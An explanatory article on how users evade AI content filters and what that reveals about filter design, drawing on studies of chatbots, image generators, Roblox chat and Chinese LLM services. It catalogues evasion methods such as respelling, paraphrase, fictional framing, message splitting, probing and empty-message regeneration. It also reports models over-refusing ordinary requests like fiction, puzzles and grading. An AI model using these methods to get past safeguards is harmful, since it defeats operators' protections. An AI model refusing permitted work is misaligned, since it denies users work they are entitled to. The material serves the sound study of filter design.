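# How users get around AI content filters, and what this shows about filter design

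## What an AI content filter is and what counts as a workaround

A content filter is an automatic check that blocks, alters or diverts a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, because of its content. Most consumer chatbots and image generators have one. Companies use them against pornography, hate speech, scams and political fakes, and sometimes for narrower business reasons. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT denied more than 250,000 requests for images of the campaigns before the US election of 2024. A workaround is a change a user makes to a request to get it past a filter that stopped it or would have stopped it. Many people who use workarounds want nothing harmful.

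Imagine a furniture shop with a chatbot on its website. The maker of one cot (a crib, in American English) has recalled it over a safety fault, and the shop does not want the chatbot to recommend that cot or improvise advice about it. The manager writes a broad rule that the chatbot must not discuss cots, and whoever sets up the filter turns the rule into a list with one entry, "cot". A parent who owns the recalled cot asks how to send it back, and the filter blocks the message. The parent tries again with "c0t", spelt with a zero, or with "baby's bed", and gets the returns form. The parent's question is compatible with the shop's aim but breaks its rule, and the filter blocks only some wordings of the question.

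### The layers behind "the filter"

The filter on a large commercial AI product is usually several checks, any of which can stop a request.

The simplest is a keyword filter, which is triggered when a listed word, phrase or combination of words appears. It only compares characters. The furniture shop uses only this kind of filter. Large image generators seem to use word lists too. Gao and colleagues analysed the published policies of 14 consumer AI products and found none that described a word list in detail, but users of the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E widely reported running into such lists. One user who had asked for a portrait concluded that "headshot" was banned, presumably because of its violent sense.

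A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to break a rule. Developers collect examples, label them by type of harm and train the classifier to reproduce the labels. Some classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models that work from a written list of harm categories. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. A word list or classifier that checks the request before the model answers is called an input filter.

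If the request gets past those, the model itself may refuse it. Developers train chat models to turn down certain requests, partly on human judgements of their answers. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer, without a separate component, which is one reason users find it hard to tell a refusal from a block.

An output filter then checks the answer before or while the user sees it. Image tools may remove or blur a finished picture. Output filters explain some blocks that puzzle users, since users control what they ask for but not what the model produces. One ChatGPT user was making pencil sketches of foxes and had one image out of four blocked. If all four came from a single request, a filter on that request would have blocked them all, so an output filter more likely blocked the finished picture.

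The last layer is a penalty on the account, which can be a warning, a suspension or a ban. Five of the 14 policies tie account restrictions to problematic content, and three mention warnings to users whose prompts seem to break the rules. Seven mention automated detectors or filters, five mention human reviewers, and five, all from companies that build their own models, mention training the model to be safer. These policies date from late 2024, and the counts are best read as minimums because a company can use a layer without announcing it. Each layer has its own strengths and weaknesses, and few operators rely on only one.

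Users usually can't tell which layer blocked a request, because a generic policy notice or a sentence like "I can't assist with that request" could come from almost any of them. Asking the chatbot for the reason rarely helps. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini told one another on Reddit that the explanations they got were nonsense, and one explained that the model has no information about what triggered the block and makes up a reason from the prompt. This is to be expected when a separate filter does the blocking and its decision is not passed to the model. Gao and colleagues drew these accounts from a sample of 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about six products. People seldom post about filters that work properly, so the sample is good evidence of what can happen but poor evidence of how often it does.

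### Two kinds of error

A filter over-blocks (a false positive) when it stops a request that the rule was not meant to stop, and misses (a false negative) when it lets through a request that the rule was meant to stop. The shop's one-word list makes both errors.

| | The rule was meant to stop the request | The rule was not meant to stop the request |
|---|---|---|
| **The filter blocks it** | Correct block: "Which cot should I buy?", while the recalled cot is still in the chatbot's catalogue | Over-blocking: "How do I return the recalled cot?" |
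| **The filter lets it through** | Miss: "Which baby's bed should I buy?" | Correct pass: "Do you sell bunk beds?" |

The words "baby's bed" have opposite effects in the two columns. They turn an over-block into a correct pass when a parent wants to return a cot, but they turn a correct block into a miss when a shopper uses them, and the chatbot may then recommend the recalled cot. Both cases look the same in the filter's log, where a message without the word "cot" went through. An operator who counts every successful workaround as a filter failure will therefore include some that corrected an over-block.

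Sorting requests into the columns requires deciding what the rule was for. If the manager wanted a person to handle every question about cots, including returns, then the filter was right to block the parent, and the "c0t" message it let through was a miss. Much of the anger on Reddit is about which column a request belongs in. Users of five of the six products complained that the filter blocked prompts that broke no rule, such as requests for pictures of children that it mistook for abuse. But users of all six also complained about blocks on horror stories, romance or battle scenes that broadly did match the published criteria, and argued that the criteria made no sense for fiction. A more accurate filter would resolve the first complaint but not the second, because there the company and its users disagree about what should count as a violation.

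### Wording, meaning and purpose

A message's wording, meaning and purpose all matter to whoever writes the rule. The wording is the string of characters, the meaning is what a competent reader takes them to say, and the purpose is what the sender wants to do with the answer. "Cot", "c0t" and "baby's bed" are three wordings with nearly the same meaning. The question "How do I take the cot apart?" can serve different purposes with the same wording and meaning. One parent wants to pack a recalled cot into a box and send it back, while another owner wants to sell theirs to a stranger who has not heard of the recall.

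A filter has direct access only to a message's wording. A classifier can estimate meaning from the wording, with some error. Purpose is harder to infer, and often nothing in the message settles it, though earlier messages or the account's history may give hints. Yet rules usually concern purposes and consequences. The furniture shop, for example, wants to avoid selling someone a dangerous bed, and it filters for the letters "cot" in the hope that they are a good enough sign of that.

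*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), a paper about people who disguise their language on social media, places messages on two scales: modulation, meaning how far the wording departs from its ordinary form, and understandability, meaning how well readers still recover the sense. Ordinary language has low modulation and high understandability, while coded language has the reverse, so outsiders can't follow it. Algospeak, the substitute words and spellings that people adopt because they believe an algorithm penalises the usual ones, scores high on both. Writers have to change their wording enough to avoid being caught without losing their audience. The paper calls the limit the Majority Understandable Modulation point, beyond which most people in the setting can no longer follow most of the conversation.

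A chatbot differs from this account in two ways. First, a disguised post on social media has to make sense to people once it gets past the filter, while the parent's "c0t" has to make sense to the language model behind the word list. How far a user can alter the wording therefore depends on how much more the model can decipher than the filter can. In the shop that gap is very large, because the filter recognizes only one spelling. Second, the paper assumes that the writer is malicious, which is reasonable for a study of toxic posts but isn't true of the parent.

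### What counts as a workaround

A workaround is a change a user makes to a request in order to get it past a filter. The user may make the change before anything is blocked, as when a parent who has heard about the shop's chatbot writes "c0t" from the start. A workaround is access-motivated when the information or content would do no harm in the user's hands.

A jailbreak is a workaround that uses a prompt to make a model drop the refusals it was trained to give. Typing "c0t" is a workaround but not a jailbreak, because the shop's model has no trained refusal about cots and the parent only had to get past a list. Everyday usage is looser. All 14 policies that Gao and colleagues studied forbid users to overcome the system's restrictions, which the paper calls "jailbreaking", and on a strict reading that would cover the parent too. This matters when someone has to decide on penalties, because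 the same word then covers both a respelt noun and a deliberate attack on the model's training. The rules also conflict with advice that companies give. DreamStudio, an image generator whose policy is among the 14, explains on its help page that the model blurs pictures it classifies as inappropriate, and tells dissatisfied users to try a different prompt.

A plain retry means sending the same request again. It doesn't work against a word list, because the same characters always give the same result, but it sometimes works against other layers. A generator makes a new picture or answer each time, which gives an output filter something new to check. On Reddit, users of five of the six products described inconsistent decisions, some of them on identical requests. A successful retry is weak evidence that something other than a word list blocked the original request.

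People also get past filters by accident. If an American parent asks the shop how to return a "crib", they get an answer because the filter doesn't list that word. The parent didn't change the request and may never learn that a filter exists. The same is true of someone who misspells "cot" as "cott". An operator reading the logs can't reliably distinguish these users from someone who chose "baby's bed" on purpose, although a blocked message from the same user a few seconds earlier strongly suggests that the rewording was deliberate.

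### From profanity filters to algospeak

Respelling to get past a filter is older than the web. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits and symbols that resemble them (so that "leet" becomes "1337"), arose on dial-up bulletin boards in the 1980s, and one theory holds that users developed it to get forbidden topics past the operators' text filters. Smith (2016), in *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*, traces it instead to swearing in online chat, but also says that the filters came before the respellings. By the mid-1990s filters had reached the general public. The American Civil Liberties Union's bulletin *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995) records that the internet provider AOL banned the word "breast" and backed down after days of protest by breast cancer patients. A few months later AOL's sign-up system rejected the English town of Scunthorpe,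 whose second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. Customer support told one resident that the town was now "Sconthorpe", and a spokeswoman confirmed, "We have renamed the town in order not to cause offense". A reader of the RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list on computer failures, pointed out that the new spelling contained the equivalent French vulgarity. When a filter blocks an innocent word because of a string inside it, this is now called the "Scunthorpe problem". For example, a filter that searched for "cot" anywhere in a message would block questions about cotton sheets and Scottish delivery addresses. The ban on "breast" was a different failure, because the filter matched the intended word but ignored how it was being used. AOL itself prescribed the workaround for Scunthorpe, and in 2004 Hotmail at first told a man named Cockburn to spell his name with a zero.

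Algospeak is the social media descendant of these earlier workarounds. The word dates from about 2021 and became widely known through an April 2022 *Washington Post* article by Taylor Lorenz, which Language Log's *Algospeak* (2022) quotes. Her examples include "unalive" for "dead" and "SA" for "sexual assault". Some of the vocabulary has since moved into offline speech, as Scientific American's *The Internet Is Making Us Fluent in Algospeak* notes of "unalive". Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, collected 70 such terms and interviewed 19 TikTok creators who had used them. Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, sorted 69 of the terms into seven types, including altered spellings such as "auti$m", abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases and words that sound alike. By that scheme "c0t" is an altered spelling and "baby's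 bed" a paraphrase. They also repeat the earlier study's distinction between leetspeak, which people used mainly to show they belonged to a group, and algospeak, which they use to avoid moderation. That is hard to reconcile with the theory that leetspeak began as a way past filters, and both motives probably play a part in each. Creators often use algospeak for harmless topics, and Klug, Steen and Yurechko, in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, found them doing so to avoid unjust penalties. In the Scunthorpe affair, AOL's customers knew that the system had rejected them, but a platform can show a video to fewer people without telling its creator. According to *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, people avoid whole areas of vocabulary "just in case", and some of those words may never have been on any list.

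## What people do when a filter stops them

When the furniture shop's filter blocks a question about the recalled cot, the parent can give up, ring the shop, complain online, or reword the question and send it again. Researchers know most about people who reword, because their attempts stay in logs and comment threads, while people who give up leave almost no record.

### What the user changes

Workarounds are easiest to sort by what the user changes, because anyone can see the change by comparing the blocked message with the revised one, without knowing anything about the sender. Each kind of change also violates a different assumption behind the filter.

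| What the user changes | At the furniture shop | The assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | "c0t", or "c o t" with spaces | A word always arrives in its listed spelling |
| The word | "baby's bed" | The list holds every name for the thing |
| The sentence | "The thing my son sleeps in is on your recall notice. What now?" | Some listed word will give the subject away |
| The stated setting | "In my story, a mother returns a recalled cot. What does your shop tell her?" | Senders are honest about what the answer is for |
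| The language or medium | The same question in French, or a photo of the recall notice | Requests arrive as text in a language the filter covers |
| The division into messages | "How do I return a co", then "t?" | One message is enough to judge by |
| Nothing (a plain retry) | The same message again | The same request always gets the same verdict |

Only some of these methods work at the furniture shop. Putting the request in a story and sending it again unchanged both fail there, because the message still contains the letters "cot". They can work against a classifier that weighs context or a model that refuses a request only some of the time.

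The manager can do much more about a changed word than a changed sentence. They can add "baby's bed" to the list, but the sentence about the thing the son sleeps in has no words they could add without blocking everyone who mentions sleep or recalls.

Respelling and rephrasing make the subject harder to recognise, but stating a setting, such as a novel, leaves the subject visible and adds a reason for asking. That reason may well be true, so a filter that ignores it will block some real novelists. If the filter gives it weight, people can get past by falsely claiming to be novelists.

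Users share these methods openly. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 videos on Sora, OpenAI's platform for making and sharing AI video. Commenters recommended putting spaces between letters, making deliberate typos, describing a character instead of naming it, using emoji, writing in another language, choosing a milder word, rewording the sentence and uploading a screenshot of the text. Nobody in the published examples advised splitting a request, claiming that it was fiction or simply retrying. This may be because a video prompt is usually a single message and much of what people make on Sora is obviously fictional.

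Several of the tips were for getting characters from a well-known American cartoon past the filter. This is more a copyright issue than a safety one, and fans and the studio would disagree about whether it is harmless. No one tested the tips, though one commenter reported that a certain misspelling worked every time. The paper concludes that many users had learnt that Sora filters by keyword. The comments are good evidence that users believed this, but much weaker evidence that Sora actually filters this way.

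Other commenters enforced rules of their own, telling people to stop using celebrities' faces without consent, to respect the dead, and not to make real people say things they never said. Shen and colleagues analysed comments without tracking individuals, so the people sharing tricks and the people objecting may have been different users. Still, the community that treated the prompt filter as a puzzle also defended one of Sora's own aims, which is to discourage the use of real people's images. An operator can't infer what most Sora users think from this sample, which is small, limited to English, and skewed towards lively discussions because the researchers excluded very short comments and videos with fewer than ten comments.

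### Guessing at the rules

Users need some idea of what set off the filter to decide what to change, but they seldom learn this from block notices. They therefore form theories from their own experience, which Gao and colleagues call "folk theories". Gao and colleagues' Reddit study is the best source on these theories. In October 2024, they searched forums devoted to six AI products for words such as "censor", "filter" and "banned", and found 5,185 posts. They reviewed these by hand, kept 1,123 relevant posts with 33,465 comments, and coded the random sample of 130 posts described earlier.

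Users most often blame a single word. Besides the user who decided that "headshot" was banned, a Midjourney user who wanted a picture of a kitchen blamed the "cutting" in "cutting board", and another blamed "blood" for blocks on Halloween pictures. Some users ran small experiments. One asked Gemini for an image of a mother and child, was refused, and got the picture after removing the child from the request. That fits a filter that reacts to the word "child", but it fits equally well with a classifier or refusal training that makes any image of a minor more likely to be blocked.

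Some statistical evidence supports theories that particular words affect whether a prompt is blocked. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists' experiences with image generators, compared the prompts that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 accepted with those it rejected. The word most strongly associated with acceptance was "safe". "Police" and "cop" were among the words most associated with rejection, while the politer "officer" was associated with acceptance. Prompts naming the children's animation company Studio Ghibli passed more often than prompts naming the horror artist Junji Ito. But these associations don't show that the filter reacts to the words themselves. A slogan hostile to the police was also associated with rejection, so "cop" may have appeared mostly in angrier prompts. The researchers warn against reading the analysis as a full audit.

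They also kept duplicate prompts in the data because DALL-E's verdicts vary by chance. This variation can mislead anyone who draws conclusions from a few attempts. Suppose a filter blocks a certain prompt half the time. If a hundred blocked users each make some useless change, such as adding "please", about fifty of them will get through on the next attempt. Those fifty have good reason to think the change worked, and some will recommend it to others. A tip can therefore spread through a forum even if it has no effect on the filter, and an operator who reads the forum may try to fix a flaw that doesn't exist.

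Other theories concern the company or the account. A ChatGPT user suspected that blocking depended on past behaviour, because the system kept stopping friends who were always trying to break it but allowed 95% of the user's own attempts. Someone else could use the names of some famous people but not Elon Musk's, and blamed the developers' personal bias. A user of Microsoft's Copilot noticed that the tool blocked a wedding of Batman and Catwoman but allowed a wedding of two other superheroes. Chance, an incomplete list of names or a deliberate rule could each produce that pattern, and the user has no way to tell which.

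Bad theories about how a filter works do harm even when nobody gets past it. One ChatGPT user complained of having to redo a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter, which used up much of their limited message allowance. Another received so many warnings "for nothing" that they began to drop ideas before typing them and eventually stopped using the image generator. In a University of Chicago article about the research, Gao suggests that such experiences could pull personal expression away from its original purpose. A count of workarounds would miss these effects, because a user who drops an idea never sends a request.

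The study counts how many products drew each kind of complaint, but not how many users had the problem. For example, it found complaints about ignored context for all six products, but one of these was Perplexity, an AI search tool that contributed only one post and three comments. More than half of the coded comments came from the ChatGPT forum. Everyone in the sample was doing creative work such as fiction and art, where violent or romantic subjects are ordinary, so someone asking a bank's chatbot about a lost card might have quite different complaints.

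### Retrying and explaining

Readers have to trust Reddit users' accounts of their own intentions. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* offers fewer examples, but their purpose is clearer because Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) wrote the blocked requests for a public benchmark. It tests how well AI tools help to design interactive stories, in which the audience's choices affect the plot. GPT Image 2, an OpenAI image generator, refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 classed four prompts, including two for puzzles, as "violative cyber content" and refused them.

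The researchers got past some refusals by resending the prompt, but for others they had to state explicitly that the content was fictitious. The paper doesn't count how often each method worked, but it reports that the "cyber" verdict on Fable 5's four prompts persisted over several attempts. Retrying helps when a filter's verdict varies between attempts, but not when the filter is consistently wrong. Filters also interfered with grading. Claude Sonnet 5, the team's grader, refused to grade one result under two of the marking schemes, so the team used grades from an older version.

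Some software retries automatically after a refusal. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a research tool that alters social media posts its users would find distressing and uses Google's Gemini to make the new images. Gemini sometimes refused lawful but sensitive material such as medical pictures, and the researchers found that identical prompts and inputs failed on some attempts and succeeded on others. They programmed the tool to retry after a failure, which solved most cases, and to request three versions at once so that at least one was likely to succeed. This is ordinary error handling, but in a filter's log it would look like a very persistent user.

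The same inconsistency appears in ordinary conversations. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations for near-identical requests that the same model had refused in one conversation and answered in another. In one pair, two people sent the open-source model Vicuna-13b exactly the same request for a somewhat violent speech of the kind gangsters give to their younger brothers. The model refused one, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation. Models pick each word partly at random, which can be enough to turn an answer into a refusal.

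Unlike retrying, stating that a request is fiction gives the system information that was missing. Someone reading "escape from the mental hospital" might reasonably hesitate until they learned that it is a level in a game. Koenitz and colleagues' statement was true, but someone else could use the same sentence as a cover story. The same problem affects Kireyev's study, which used a language model to sort users' replies to refusals. The category for jailbreak attempts includes "persona play", in which the user asks the model to speak as a character, so a novelist's request for a villain's monologue could easily end up there.

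Users sometimes assign a model a role for reasons unrelated to safety rules. In the GenAI4IDN tests, several models did poorly on story-design tasks because they treated the tasks as factual questions. When asked about a game character's childhood fear of bananas, one replied that it knew of no such game and didn't want to make things up. The researchers solved this by telling the models to act as a narrative designer who invents content. An operator who treats every assigned role as a sign of evasion would flag that prompt too.

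### The same methods in harmful hands

In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied an online gaming platform with many players under 18, where much of the evasion was dangerous. Roblox's filter checks messages between players rather than requests to an AI system, but here too users can try again after being stopped, in this case when the filter replaces objectionable text with hash marks. The researchers recorded the public chat of four games and extracted 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked all or part of 88,273 of them, about 4%. Among the messages it let through, the researchers found grooming, sexual content, threats, harassment and requests for personal details.

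To see how people got around a chat game's filter, researchers read 12,612 messages connected with 94 users whose messages it had masked before. They sorted the workarounds into six techniques: splitting the content over several messages, rephrasing it, altering the spelling, using code words, replacing letters with look-alike symbols, and probing, which means trying one variant after another to learn what the filter allows. Splitting was the most common. A chat game makes it easy because players type short lines in quick succession and other players read them as one conversation.

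These techniques overlap heavily with the tips under the Sora videos and with what a parent might do at the furniture shop. A parent who tries "c0t", then "baby's bed", then a whole new sentence is probing the filter, and so was the ChatGPT user who redid a message ten times. The technique alone is weak evidence of whether someone means harm. On Roblox, the danger came from the content and from who received it, possibly a child. Even there, people evaded the filter for different purposes. It also masks players' own personal details, so some of them were putting only themselves at risk.

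The 94 users aren't representative of Roblox players in general. Kaushik and colleagues chose people with at least seven masked messages because they expected them to be the most likely to evade the filter, and kept reading cases until they found no new techniques. This is a sensible way to compile a list of methods, but without a comparison group it can't show what share of players evade the filter, or whether players whose messages have been masked evade it more than others. A small number of users sent most of the masked messages. If this holds elsewhere, a total count of evasions will mostly reflect the behavior of a few persistent people.

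### How common workarounds are, and how many are harmless

The studies of Reddit, Sora and Roblox can't show how common workarounds are, because they all started with people who had posted about a filter, joined a busy discussion or triggered the filter repeatedly. Tracking what happened after all blocked requests would give a better estimate.

Kireyev comes closest to measuring what people do after a refusal. The study covers 15 models and analyses conversations whose opening message got more than a negligible score from OpenAI's moderation classifier. For the combinations of model and data source with enough data, the paper's counts add up to 22,242 conversations in which the model refused the opening message. The user sent another message in 3,046 of them, or about 14%. Among the follow-up messages that contained text, 58% retried or rephrased the refused request and another 20% escalated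 with jailbreak-style tactics. When the model had answered the request, 6.5% of follow-up messages used such tactics. The 58% is harder to interpret, because people often refine a request after a good answer too.

Most people who replied to a refusal pressed on with the same request, but the great majority didn't reply at all. At most 14% of refusals were followed by an immediate second attempt in the same conversation. Many users would have left after one answer anyway, so Kireyev also estimated the effect of the refusal itself by comparing near-identical requests. In seven of 13 combinations of model and data source, a refusal lowered the likelihood that users would continue by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

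In one large set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message made the model produce another answer, and in a spot check that answer often contained what it had just refused. A search for suspicious wording would have missed these retries because the messages contained no text.

The 14% figure probably underestimates persistence. The study treats each conversation separately, so a person who opened a new chat and tried again counts as having left. Such retries could be common, since in Kireyev's samples of the riskier requests in one of the collections, between 34% and 96% of conversations, depending on the model, came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. On the other hand, users of both services tend to be enthusiasts and testers, who may push back against refusals more than most customers would. The study also measures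 only refusals by models, and people may behave differently when a separate filter blocks them with a fixed notice.

Some people take the request to another company's chatbot, and others accept the refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support, and 13 of them had met refusals while doing so. Because the participants volunteered, the survey can't show how common refusals are in general. The study also interviewed six users. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age when the system replied that it couldn't give medical advice, although he hadn't asked for any. Another said they had switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, and Gemini gave at least some guidance. Others came to accept the refusal, and one decided that it was "just a machine trying to be safe". In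 the first company's log, users who switch look the same as users who accept the refusal.

No one yet knows what share of workarounds are harmless. Kireyev's classification records whether people kept trying, but not whether their requests would have done harm. The score used to select the conversations doesn't show this either, because the selection included a request for a gangster's speech, which the paper labels as creative writing. Tang and colleagues asked people what they had meant, but only about refusals in general and in a very small group. An operator is better placed to find out than an outside researcher. It could draw a random sample of blocked requests, follow each account's next few attempts, including those in new chats, and have reviewers compare the original request with the rule's purpose. If the text doesn't make the user's purpose clear, the operator would have to ask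 the user.

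## Why keyword lists block too much and catch too little

A keyword filter needs a list of words and a rule for deciding whether a message contains one of them. If a furniture shop's list contains only "cot", a rule that matches those letters anywhere will block a customer's question about delivery to Scotland, but a rule that matches only whole words will let it through.

### Four matching rules

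Substring matching is the broadest rule. It looks for the letters "cot" even inside longer words, so it catches "cots" and "cotbed". It also blocks customers who ask for an apricot cushion, a sofa small enough for a cottage or delivery to Scotland. This is the Scunthorpe problem again, and companies kept making the mistake long after AOL did. Techdirt's *The Scunthorpe Problem, And Why AI Is Not A Silver Bullet* (2018) reports that Google's SafeSearch apparently stopped people from finding local businesses with Scunthorpe in their names. Some filters replace the offending letters with milder ones instead of blocking the message, which has turned "classic" into "clbuttic".

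The shop's filter uses whole-word matching, which blocks a word only when it stands alone, with a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the message on either side. It lets through Scotland, apricots and cottages, but also "cots" and "cotbed", because it treats them as different words. The rule also can't separate two meanings of one word, so it blocks an American who asks the shop for a "cot" and probably wants a folding camp bed. Whole-word matching would have spared the residents of Scunthorpe, but it doesn't help people with the surname Butts, the subject of Vice's *life on the internet is hard when your last name is butts*. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the rule needs extra software to guess where each word begins and ends.

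Phrase matching looks for several words in a fixed order. If the shop lists "which cot", the filter blocks "Which cot should I buy?" and lets the parent ask how to return one. But changing the word order or adding a word in the middle ("which wooden cot") breaks the match.

A combination rule matches a message that contains all of its words, in any order. *Service-Level Censorship*, by Batke and Edelson, describes how Chinese internet companies carry out government censorship. It quotes a worker's example, in which "concentration camp" is sensitive only together with "Xinjiang". The shop could list "cot" with "buy". That would catch more sentences than the phrase does, but it would also catch a message from a parent who wants to return a cot and buy something else.

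The table shows how the four rules handle eight messages. The shop wants to allow the first three and block the other five, which ask for advice on buying a cot.

| Message | Substring "cot" | Whole word "cot" | Phrase "which cot" | "Cot" with "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you deliver to Scotland?" | Over-blocks | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "How do I return the recalled cot?" | Over-blocks | Over-blocks | Correct | Correct |
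| "I'm returning my cot. Can I buy a bunk bed instead?" | Over-blocks | Over-blocks | Correct | Over-blocks |
| "Which cot should I buy?" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Should I buy this cot?" | Correct | Correct | Misses | Correct |
| "Which cots do you recommend?" | Correct | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| "Which c0t should I buy?" | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| "Which baby's bed should I buy?" | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

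The number of errors in each column depends on which messages go into the table, but the trade-off between over-blocking and misses doesn't. Every message that contains "cot" as a whole word also contains it as a substring, and every message that matches the phrase or the combination contains the whole word. A narrower rule therefore blocks only messages that the broader rule also blocks, so it can't increase over-blocking or reduce misses.

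No rule catches "c0t" or "baby's bed", because neither contains the listed letters. The obvious response is to add them to the list.

### Why more entries don't solve it

Suppose users can write each letter of a word normally or replace it with one of three look-alikes, and can leave each gap between letters empty or fill it with a space or a full stop. Each letter then has four possible forms and each gap has three, so "cot", with three letters and two gaps, has 4³ × 3² = 576 spellings. A word of *n* letters has 4ⁿ × 3ⁿ⁻¹ spellings, and each additional letter multiplies the total by 12. A seven-letter word such as "playpen" has 4⁷ × 3⁶ = 11,943,936 spellings.

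This count leaves out doubled letters, dropped letters and ordinary typing mistakes, so the real number is higher. Most of the possible spellings are ugly, and few people would type them. But a user needs only one spelling missing from the list to get past it, even though a computer could easily generate all 576 forms of "cot" and store the 12 million forms of "playpen". It makes more sense to convert look-alike characters back into ordinary letters before the check than to list every spelling.

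Generated entries also block more harmless text. In leetspeak, "7" stands for "t", so a complete list of spellings for "cot" would include "co7". CO7 is also a postcode district in Essex, so customers around Brightlingsea could no longer give the shop their delivery address.

No formula produces names like "baby's bed" or "crib", so somebody has to think of each one or find it in the log. Each name also blocks some harmless requests. Under substring matching, "crib" blocks a request to describe a fabric, because "describe" contains it, and "baby's bed" blocks a request for a lamp for a baby's bedroom. Whole-word matching avoids both errors, but it still blocks a parent who wants a shelf to hang above the baby's bed.

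Entries can also outlive the problem that prompted them. In *Update on filtered list posts*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Olivier (2020) quotes another member, Joseph Touch, who explains that a filter had been stopping posts because of an entry for "hookup", added a few years earlier after a flurry of spam. The spammers presumably meant sex, but people who write about early networks have other reasons to use the word. Olivier explains that such scanners drop messages without warning the sender because spammers forge return addresses, so the warnings would go to strangers. People are slow to complain when their posts vanish without notice, which helps keep bad entries on the list.

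### What a word list removed from C4

Word lists block too much even when nobody is trying to evade them. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a huge collection of English web pages that developers have used to train language models such as Google's T5. Its makers discarded every page containing any word from a public list of obscenities. The list filtered training data, not users' requests, but it worked on the same principle as the shop's list.

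*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this step. The list removed about 8% of the pages, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text, which fell from 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. This is probably largely because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and a single one was enough to remove the whole page.

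Most of the discarded pages weren't pornography. The researchers sorted 100,000 of them into 50 groups by vocabulary, and the largely sexual groups held only 31% of the pages. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be discarded than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these discussed topics such as same-sex marriage.

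They also used a program that estimates a text's English dialect. The list removed 42% of the pages labeled African American English and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned. The program was trained on tweets and census data, and its labels don't show who wrote a page. If it relies partly on words that are also on the list, it will exaggerate the gap. The list isn't the main reason these dialects are rare in C4. Pages in African American English made up 0.07% of the final corpus and would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. Trained classifiers make unequal errors too, so replacing a list with a classifier doesn't automatically solve this problem.

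The words on the list came from a tool that kept a search engine from suggesting rude completions. A needless match there removed one suggestion, but in C4 it removed an entire page. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on a corpus filtered this way to work worse on text from and about the people it leaves out. They advise against using blocklists to build web corpora, and add that hateful text often contains no listed word.

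### Five Chinese chat services

China is an unusually good place to study word filters in working chatbots, because the law there can hold companies liable for illegal content on their services. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for a February 2026 security conference, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions that they expected some services to block. They used English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese versions of each question, for a total of 240.

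Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed every question into each service's website five times, always in a new chat. It also recorded the data that passed between the website and the browser, which showed whether a service had blocked the question on arrival, around the time of a web search, or while sending the answer. The recordings sometimes also contained text that did not stay on the screen.

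Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. A question counts toward these totals whether it was blocked in one of five attempts or in all five. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions by this measure, but only 42% of the attempts (504 of 1,200). The researchers chose the questions to provoke blocks, so the figures don't show how often these services block ordinary users.

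When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question on arrival, it did so in all five runs, as one would expect of a word list. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. A filter based only on meaning would have treated the translations alike, although the difference could also reflect company policies that vary by audience.

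For every question that a service blocked on arrival, the researchers found at least one combination of its keywords that triggered the filter without the rest of the sentence. This is the strongest evidence that the services use keyword lists. A badly trained classifier might also react to bare keywords, but combined with the consistent verdicts, this result makes a keyword list more likely. Small wording changes got every blocked question past every filter.

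According to Ablove and colleagues' conference slides, the question that services most often blocked on arrival was "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" In both Chinese scripts, four of the five services also blocked "What does 'May 35th' mean?" Counting on from May 31, May 35th is June 4, the date of the Tiananmen massacre, and people coined the phrase to avoid naming it. The phrase now triggers filters too, even when someone only asks what it means.

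Blocks on answers were much less regular. Of the 349 questions for which a service blocked an answer, only 29 had their answers blocked in all five runs. The output filters may still have been consistent, because a model writes a different answer each time and may or may not use a listed word. If the answers to a question contain a listed word 60% of the time, a consistent filter will block all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), which happens to be close to 29 in 349.

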